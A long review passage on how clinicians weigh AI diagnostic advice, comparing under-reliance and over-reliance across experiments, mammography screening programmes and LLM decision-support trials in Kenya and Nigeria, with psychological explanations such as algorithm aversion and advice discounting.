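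RareLens flagged 78.4% of the rare-disease cases, about 291 patients, while the physicians who saw its output flagged 56.9%, about 211, so they must have overruled at least 80 correct flags. Across all 1,287 cases, they changed between 72 and 78 right answers to wrong ones. Under-reliance was therefore at least slightly more common than over-reliance. The true difference is probably larger, because the 80 excludes patients without a rare disease whom RareLens correctly cleared and the physicians flagged anyway.

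These studies fit the pattern in the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, where teams missed right suggestions more than twice as often as they gave up right answers for wrong ones. But there are too few studies, and their tasks differ too much, to give a typical ratio for medicine.

### What the meta-analyses can settle

There is much more evidence on the overall accuracy of people who work with AI. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone, and they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better one.

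A person who accepts an AI's wrong answer makes the same error as the AI, so people can only perform worse than the AI by overruling it too often or in the wrong cases. The size of that loss therefore doesn't measure how many wrong answers people accepted, and the meta-analysis can't show that under-reliance is the more frequent error.

To find out whether wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good, researchers need to compare assisted clinicians with unassisted ones. According to Bokov and colleagues, meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians with LLMs did better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, type of case and study design, and there was a substantial risk of bias, including publication bias, where studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

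If the average benefit is real, clinicians gain more from accepting right LLM advice than they lose from accepting wrong advice, though the same doctor could do both. In the screening study, physicians with RareLens detected many more rare diseases than physicians without it, but many fewer than RareLens alone. The GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues also found a large gap between the AI alone and the physicians who could use it, but the physicians' final scores include cases in which they never asked for the relevant advice.

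### Who is giving the advice, and to whom

An AI's accuracy matters most relative to that of the person it advises. In the study of hormonal diseases, PULSE was right in 47 of the 82 cases and the average junior specialist in 28, so the cases in which only PULSE was right outnumbered those in which only the junior specialist was right by 19. A senior specialist working without AI was right in 54 cases, seven more than PULSE, although with so few cases that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, habitually rejecting PULSE's advice would make the junior specialists less accurate than they could be, while the greater risk for the senior specialist would be accepting it too readily.

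The balance can also vary by disease. The junior specialists were right in only 25.6% of cases involving the rarest diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. PULSE's accuracy did not decline significantly as diseases became rarer. A doctor who trusts the AI equally for every disease may therefore rely on it too much for familiar diseases and too little for unfamiliar ones.

Many researchers expect experts to under-rely on AI and novices to over-rely on it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

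Studies fairly consistently find that novices are more likely to follow wrong advice. The least experienced mammography readers were the most susceptible to wrong suggestions, and physicians outside radiology followed wrong advice on chest X-rays more often than radiologists did. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents assessed written breast-imaging cases, and the odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the less advanced. This result agrees with the other findings, but the size of the effect is unreliable because the sample was small.

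The evidence that experts reject more right advice is weaker. In the mammography study, the most experienced readers chose the wrong category after a right suggestion slightly less often than the least experienced did (17.7% compared with 20.3%). In the chest X-ray study, radiologists made far fewer errors after right advice than the other physicians did. But these figures are weak evidence of how experts respond to being corrected, because a radiologist who can read the image without help will give the right answer whatever she thinks of the AI.

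To test for expert neglect, researchers have to look only at cases that the clinician first got wrong and the AI got right. Suppose an expert has 10 such cases and rejects the AI's answer in 6, while a novice has 40 and rejects it in 12. The expert rejects 60% of the corrections and the novice 30%, but the novice makes twice as many errors by rejecting them. Experts could therefore reject correct advice at a higher rate than novices and still make fewer errors as a result.

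### When the advice is hard to check

Clinicians can reject wrong advice more easily when they can test it quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The chest X-ray experiment is consistent with this. Whether the advice was right mattered especially in two cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where human readers are known to be weak. A physician who doesn't think to look there can't easily tell that the advice is wrong.

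An AI's mistake may be especially hard to catch when it reports nothing. A radiologist can check a suspicious spot that the AI marks on a mammogram by examining that spot, but she has to search the whole image to find a cancer it failed to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was none. They also looked at these images with fewer and shorter glances. Some of them may therefore have missed the cancer because they searched less, and so never had a suspicion of their own to weigh against the AI's result.

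Clinicians are more likely to under-rely on AI when the right answer seems strange. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be a particular problem in rare diseases, where the AI's most valuable suggestions are often the ones clinicians least expect, but they did not test this. When the physicians in their study were choosing among therapies, RareLens led them to correct 80% of their errors and change none of their right answers to wrong ones. At screening, they corrected 49.8% of their errors and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. The treatment sample was small, so this is only a hint that physicians find good advice easier to recognise at that stage.

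In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues also found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the features that made teams trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted whether the AI was right. An explanation can therefore reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at the same time.

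### More frequent or more costly

Even if clinicians reject right advice more often, accepting wrong advice could do more harm. In the opening example, the doctor with the better AI rejects right advice 18 times and accepts wrong advice 6 times. If each accepted error harms patients more than three times as much as each rejected correction, her over-reliance does more harm overall.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the more serious error for ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a chatbot's right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so the patient still gets the usual standard of care. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose.

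This is a good reason for caution when the usual care is safe, but it is less convincing when that care often fails. Without RareLens, the physicians in the screening study missed almost two-thirds of the patients with a rare disease, so relying on their own judgment was dangerous for those patients. A hospital may have moral or legal reasons to worry more about the harm its software causes than about the harm it fails to prevent, but a patient whose doctor dismisses a correct warning of cancer suffers as much as one whose doctor accepts a false all-clear.

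In diagnosis, rejecting right AI advice and accepting wrong advice can each lead to a missed disease or a false alarm, so the harm depends heavily on what the AI advised.

| | The AI says disease is present | The AI says disease is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor rejects right advice | Missed disease | False alarm |
| The doctor accepts wrong advice | False alarm | Missed disease |

The mammography studies show that over-reliance on AI can lead to false alarms or missed cancers. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers were particularly likely to follow the supposed AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the most experienced readers. In a clinic, this could lead to unnecessary tests and biopsies. In the study that AuntMinnie describes, accepting the AI's mistake meant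 missing a cancer.

Among the trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied, under-reliance on an AI teammate was less common than over-reliance but more extreme when it occurred. The teams usually muted an unreliable AI too late. The 18% of muting decisions that came too early were almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of about twenty.

The physicians who screened for rare diseases faced a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. If they had followed RareLens every time, they would have detected about 80 more of the 371 patients with a rare disease, but they would also have raised roughly 70 to 165 more false alarms among the 916 patients without one. The false-alarm range is an estimate based on figures from Chen and colleagues, who report overall accuracies between 76.4% and 82.9% for RareLens, the assisted physicians and the unassisted physicians, and about the same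 rate of false alarms for both groups of physicians.

If a missed disease and a false alarm were equally bad, the physicians' scepticism would have done little harm and might have helped. But patients with rare diseases wait an average of 4.7 years for a diagnosis, according to Chen and colleagues, while a false alarm at this stage leads mainly to further tests. If missing a rare disease is even three times as bad as investigating a patient who doesn't have one, the physicians would have done better to follow RareLens every time.

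## Do clinicians discount AI in everyday practice?

Clinicians often dismiss AI warnings in everyday practice, including many that reviewers later judge to be sound. Field records show how clinicians behave with real patients and little time, but they seldom include the right answer, so it is harder to tell neglect from good judgment than it is in an experiment.

### Too many marks on the mammogram

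Mammography has the longest record of everyday use. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image. According to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, CAD use with digital screening mammograms in the United States grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. A radiologist first read the images without help, then looked at the marks and decided whether to change her assessment.

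*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Yet they found 41 cancers on their own and 8 more with the software, so radiologists who reject almost every mark can still benefit from the few they accept.

Most of the software's marks deserved to be rejected. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested the software on mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that surfaced before their next screening. The software made 340 marks, almost three per woman, and placed at least one on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. Only about 18 marks fell on a visible abnormality at the site of a cancer. True marks would be much rarer in ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer. At the same rate of marking, the software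 would make about 2,800 marks per 1,000 women, of which perhaps a dozen would fall on a cancer. The radiologist would already have noticed most of those cancers.

Radiologists also dismissed correct marks. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) gave eight radiologists 300 old mammograms, including 66 with a cancer that the original readers had missed. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks. They may have been following a habit from the clinic, where almost all marks are false, even though more than a fifth of the study's mammograms showed cancer. But they may also have looked again at the marked spots and still seen nothing suspicious, so the 71% doesn't necessarily mean that they dismissed the marks without checking.

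Accepting more prompts would also have led to more false alarms. In the same experiment, CAD raised the share of cancers that radiologists found by 9.9%, but it also raised the share of women they called back by 12.1%. With CAD, the 19 radiologists in the 120-woman study detected 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, but they also gave false alarms in 24% of their readings of healthy women, up from 17%.

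Computer-aided detection (CAD) showed little clear benefit in practice. Radiology Today reports a 2011 study of 1.6 million film mammograms in which CAD led to more false alarms without improving cancer detection. CAD was often so inaccurate that dismissing its marks would not count as automation neglect.

### A safety net in Germany

Newer software gives far fewer warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI. If a radiologist using the viewer judged the images normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

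| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
| The AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist judged them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| She accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| The tests found breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, compared with 2.6% of CAD marks in Freer and Ulissey's study. They had more reason to accept these alerts, because at least 9% of them (204 of 2,233) led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

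The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study does not establish how many of those women had cancer. The number would be about 220 if the radiologists had accepted alerts at random, and zero if they had chosen perfectly. Even if only 1 in 20 of the women had cancer, the rejections would have led to about 58 missed diagnoses.

A small chance of cancer could have justified accepting an alert, because the next step was only a conference in which the two readers and a head radiologist discussed the images. Accepting every alert would have added at most 1,156 conferences to the AI group's 32,341, an increase of about 4%. It would also have led to more recalls, since about half of the accepted alerts resulted in one.

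Radiologists seem to have given the alerts some thought. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those on which the AI gave no verdict. But the acceptance rate may overstate how receptive radiologists were overall. The AI's "normal" tags were visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged images in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's initial lack of a zoom function. Radiologists could not see alerts after switching, so their avoidance of the AI was not counted as rejection.

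After adjusting for this selection, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. The study was not randomised, but the result suggests that radiologists benefited from the AI even though they rejected half of its alerts.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

Language models are now used to give similar warnings in general practice. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees were co-authors.

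In the tool's first version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the tool's responses 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated none as unsafe, but they noticed many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice.

Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant there was advice she could open or ignore. For serious problems, a red pop-up appeared that she had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could still leave her decision unchanged.

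From January to April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic had the tool. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. They tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check of at least one part of the record still produced a red alert. At the start, this share was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so clinicians who had the warnings were leaving about as many problems unaddressed as those who did not.

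Some clinicians never saw the warnings in time, which may explain part of what looks like almost complete neglect. The software was slow when many people used it at once, and early on the red alerts did not appear reliably. Some clinicians were also used to writing up a visit later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda had found in testing that even a short delay mattered, because clinicians felt uncomfortable reversing a plan they had just explained to a patient. An experiment with written cases would not reveal this problem.

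Penda sped up the software and, in March, began to promote it. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers coached clinicians who rarely acted on it. Clinicians also learned their own left-in-red rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unaddressed, and how it ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Within the AI group, the rate reached zero among the most responsive tenth of clinicians but rose toward the end among the least responsive tenth.

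To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower error rates were in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after promotion began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
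| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

After the campaign to promote the tool began, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for much of the improvement, but the software had also become faster. The differences between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment could also be due to chance.

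Leaving a warning unaddressed was not always a mistake. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in fewer than half (46%) of the visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, compared with 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. They found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the last treatment check was red. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors. The reviewers' judgments are also uncertain, because two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

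Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Missing or ignoring a warning could still harm individual patients. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

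### The same tool without a campaign

A randomised trial at the same network tested the tool without any incentives to use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included lasting symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for the uneven distribution of patients across clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit was probably modest. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have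 missed a smaller effect.

The trial also provides the most direct evidence of neglect in everyday practice. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. It had rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice it considered appropriate. Most of them were therefore probably cases of under-reliance.

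Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so the panel evidently objected to many cases of partial compliance too. A count of accepted and rejected alerts would not show this. For example, if an alert recommends a blood test and a different drug, a clinician who orders only the test has acted on the alert but may still have given it too little weight.

These findings do not show that more compliance would have prevented treatment failures. Most patients recovered anyway, and a better decision about a mild infection may make no difference within two weeks. The panel also judged the advice from written records, and a study in Nigeria gives reason to be cautious about such judgments.

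### Reviewers who never met the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. The workers then received comments from an LLM and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The workers' plans were never used in treatment, so this was not quite everyday practice, but the physicians who graded them had met the patients.

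The health workers followed 34% of the changes that the LLM recommended. This would suggest considerable neglect by the measures used in Kenya, but only 53% of the recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's own, and 35% would have moved it further away. The workers followed 37% of the former and 34% of the latter, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. If they had trusted the LLM more, they would have adopted more of both. They also said that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, so we can't infer much about how often clinicians follow a tool from how highly they rate it.

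The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's comments reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Academic physicians who read the records of 59 selected patients judged that the LLM had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 points. The physicians who had treated those same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

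The disagreement was mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risk. The treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the pills. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. If the second is right, some clinical officers in Kenya may also have had good reasons to ignore advice that looked appropriate on paper. But red alerts in Kenya covered only serious problems, so they may have been more reliable than the LLM's general comments in Nigeria.

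Written records can also overstate the tool's benefit, because a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence to her notes without changing the patient's care. At Penda, notes in the AI group grew to about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Korom and colleagues found a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors when physicians graded the records, and a 21.5% reduction when another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded them. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1's figure may be higher because the clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to check.

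### The outcomes nobody records

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who acted on an alert from AI Consult and referred a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If she had dismissed the alert, the visit record would have looked the same as one where a clinician correctly dismissed a false alarm.

In general, clinicians learn whether the AI was right only if someone orders further tests.

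| | The clinician follows the AI | The clinician overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI warns of disease | Tests usually show who was right | The answer usually remains unknown |
| The AI reports no disease | The answer usually remains unknown | Tests usually show who was right |

Most of these systems give warnings, and when doctors reject one, the hospital usually doesn't learn whether it was correct. These rejected warnings are the cases that matter most for automation neglect. The hospital can count how many accepted warnings were false alarms, but it can't calculate what share of the correct warnings its doctors rejected.

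Besides giving alerts, the AI in PRAIM tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. In the AI group, 8,032 of these still went to a conference, and the programme recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. After accepted safety-net alerts, it found more than one for every three recalls. Many of the 1,905 recalls may therefore have happened because radiologists gave the AI's normal tag too little weight, although in some cases one of the two radiologists had not used the AI viewer. The 1,156 rejected alerts can't be checked in the same way, because rejecting an alert did not lead to a test.

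Cancers diagnosed later can help show whether radiologists were right to reject an alert. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up and found that Google's AI would have detected 25% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Eisemann and colleagues planned a similar follow-up of two to three years for the alerts that German radiologists rejected. Follow-up will not settle every case, because a cancer that appears two years later may not have been visible at the time, and a slow-growing one may not appear within the period. Some early cancers would never have harmed the patient, so a radiologist who rejected an alert about one of them may have spared her unnecessary treatment. Of the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never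 cause harm.

Another solution is to test patients whether or not a clinician orders it. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with symptoms in the relevant age and sex groups. About 11% of the adults eligible for anaemia testing had an abnormal result. The physicians, whose plans were the standard elsewhere in the study, had not ordered a test for more than nine in ten of those with abnormal results. The LLM did little better. Its comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, and only one was positive. Without the extra testing, nearly all the patients with anaemia would have seemed not to need a test.

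## Why do experts discount accurate AI, and when are they right to?

The simplest explanation for automation neglect is that doctors don't believe the AI is accurate, but this can't account for the result of the radiology experiment, where only 16% of participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. If those participants had ignored its predictions and everyone else had given them full weight, the average weight on the AI would have been about 0.84. Agarwal and colleagues estimated 0.26, or 0.60 after correcting for how radiologists use the probability scale. The weights they estimated for individual radiologists also centred close to the overall figure, so the low average didn't come from a few radiologists ignoring the AI.

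A weaker version of the explanation is harder to rule out. A radiologist can call the AI accurate and still underestimate it, or think that she is better. The participants had seen the AI's accuracy on each finding, but nobody asked them to state in numbers how accurate they believed it was. A researcher could ask each radiologist how many of 100 ill patients and how many of 100 healthy ones she expects the AI to flag. If she says 90 and 10, she believes that a flag should multiply the odds of disease by nine, so she is failing to act on her own belief if she only doubles them. If she says 90 and 45, she is right to double the odds, given her low opinion of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave open which of these describes their participants.

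### Seeing the machine make a mistake

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for reluctance to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing an algorithm err. In one of their five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 students, some saw how well they did so themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast that came close.

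In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model outperformed the participants, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow route shrugs it off but may stop using a satnav that does the same.

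The finding is hard to apply to the radiologists. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, whereas a radiologist can move partway toward the AI's prediction. The radiologists' 50 practice cases showed only the X-ray and the AI's output. They could spot an AI error only by trusting their own reading over the AI's, so they had little chance to become disillusioned with it.

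*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Doctors who use an AI in a hospital see many of its mistakes, so if those mistakes caused lasting aversion, the rejection rate should have risen.

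The experts may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It is unclear which, because the rejection rate doesn't show who was right. Either way, experience did not make them more averse to the tool. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found that lay people often prefer advice from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average of other people's estimates. The first group moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30%.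 Researchers in the field who heard about a similar experiment from Logg and colleagues predicted the reverse.

This is consistent with the work on aversion, because Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen any results. It is also consistent with automation neglect. The 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved far more weight than one person's guess. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it more weight than they gave other people, but they still gave it too little, moving less than halfway toward it.

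### Discounting everyone's advice

People may give an AI's advice too little weight because they give advice in general too little weight. Logg and colleagues summarise a long line of research, including work by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people typically moved 30% to 35% of the way toward another person's estimate when they should have moved about 50%.

The 50% comes from a short calculation. Suppose two people's errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. If one of them puts a weight of w on the other's estimate and the rest on her own, the variance of her final error is w² + (1 − w)². This is lowest, at 0.50, when w is 0.5. It is 0.58 when w is 0.3, so moving too little makes her slightly less accurate. The loss is larger when the adviser is better. If the adviser's error variance is 0.5, the best weight is two-thirds, which gives a final variance of 0.33. Someone who still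 moves 30% of the way has a final variance of 0.54.

People can have good reasons to discount what a colleague tells them, such as doubts about the colleague's competence or memory. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments designed to remove such reasons. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. They drew some balls themselves and could learn what a partner had drawn from the same urn. A partner's ball is as informative as one's own, so participants should give both equal weight.

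| How participants learned about the partner's draws | Shortfall in response, compared with their own draws |
|---|---|
| Talking to the partner | 54% |
| The experimenter told them | 87% |
| The experimenter told them, and then they talked | 46% |
| They watched the partner draw | 41% |
| On a screen, in an online version | 17% |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 500 people in Chennai, the fourth from another with 292 adults there, and the last from 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. Distrust is unlikely to explain why people ignored a ball they had just watched their partner draw. Most people also didn't know they were discounting their partner's draws. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated their own draws and their partner's alike, but they responded 15% less to their partner's. A radiologist could therefore sincerely say that she values the AI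 and still give it too little weight.

Effort seems to be part of the cause. In the online experiment, participants normally clicked a button to draw their own balls. When the balls appeared without a click, the shortfall shrank to 4%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A radiologist searches the image to reach her own reading, while the AI's number simply appears beside it. Conlon and colleagues mention medical experts who use AI tools as one case where their finding might apply, though an X-ray is much harder to interpret than a coloured ball.

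General discounting could account for all of the radiologists' neglect, or it could predict more neglect than they showed, depending on which estimates are right. By the main estimates, they responded about 70% less to the AI's evidence than to their own, which is within the range in the table. By the estimates corrected for calibration, they responded only about 6% less. Kovach and colleagues also found automation neglect when they fitted the log-odds formula to age judgments that members of the public made from photographs, so automation neglect can occur without medical training.

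### Confidence and expertise

A person who overrates her own judgment will discount advice even if she has an accurate opinion of the adviser. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people who had to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers. Each chose whether her bonus would depend on an algorithm's estimate or a person's. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those whose alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% of those whose alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger who would see the same information.

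There is less evidence of this among the radiologists. Martin measured overconfidence as a radiologist's average confidence minus her accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more overconfident gained about 0.34 percentage points less from the AI, but the association could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Overconfident radiologists should also give their own reading a weight above 1, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.88, or 0.64 after correcting for calibration.

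Professionals outside medicine seem to discount advice more than lay people do. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. One question asked how likely it was that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The public gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals heavily discounted all the advice, whatever its label. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups were given the algorithm's advice.

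The evidence that professionals discount advice is stronger than the evidence that discounting it hurt them. Accuracy was measured on only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice was better off. The groups differed in gender as well as expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the public. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that male radiologists were 6 percentage points more likely than female ones to override the AI, so gender could explain some of the difference in how much the two groups discounted advice.

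Professional identity is another possible cause. Diagnosis is a large part of a radiologist's identity, and she may resent a machine that does it better. Logg and colleagues repeat the story that clinicians disbelieved Meehl's findings in the 1950s, but they describe such stories as anecdotes. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes and others in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Wounded pride and ordinary overconfidence could explain that result equally well.

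Experts' attachment to their own judgment seems to explain why they discount AI better than hostility to machines does. The security professionals did not discount AI advice more than a colleague's. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as an AI's, but the label did not significantly change their accuracy.

Loss of control doesn't explain the radiologists' neglect either. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The radiologists underweighted the AI even though they had complete control over their final estimates.

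### A number without a reason

A radiologist may discount an AI's 60% estimate that a heart is enlarged because she knows the reasons for her own judgment but not for the AI's. If so, we would expect her to make better use of advice that comes with something she can check. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of presenting an AI's output to 69 physicians. Radiologists benefited from the AI, particularly when its output came with supporting material. But with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, experts were 20 percentage points less accurate than non-experts. The kind of supporting material therefore seems to matter, though the comparison is rough with so few physicians.

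When the AI gives no reasons, a radiologist also can't tell how far its evidence overlaps with hers. This offers a defence of discounting, since what looks like neglect may partly be a rough allowance for overlap. In the earlier example of the shadow, underweighting the flag almost made up for ignoring the overlap. A weight of 0.32 would have made up for it fully, by reducing the likelihood ratio from 9 to the correct 2, and that is close to the radiologists' estimated weight of 0.26.

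Discounting the AI by the same amount every time is too crude to excuse the radiologists completely. If the AI has picked up something the doctor missed, its evidence deserves full weight. When a prediction should lower her estimate but she raises it instead, giving the prediction less weight reduces the error but doesn't correct it. We could test whether radiologists discount the AI deliberately by estimating the weight they give it on each finding. They should trust it more on findings where its readings overlap less with their own. If the weight is the same for every finding, the discount is probably a habit.

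### Lawsuits

Fear of being sued could lead a doctor to discount AI or to rely on it more. If she dismisses a tumour that an AI flagged, the patient's lawyer can use the record of the warning against her, so she has a reason to accept flags. But if she follows the AI into a mistake, a jury may think that she let a machine do her job. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. This suggests that a doctor might worry about how reliance on AI will look, but people who disapprove of it would not necessarily find her liable for malpractice.

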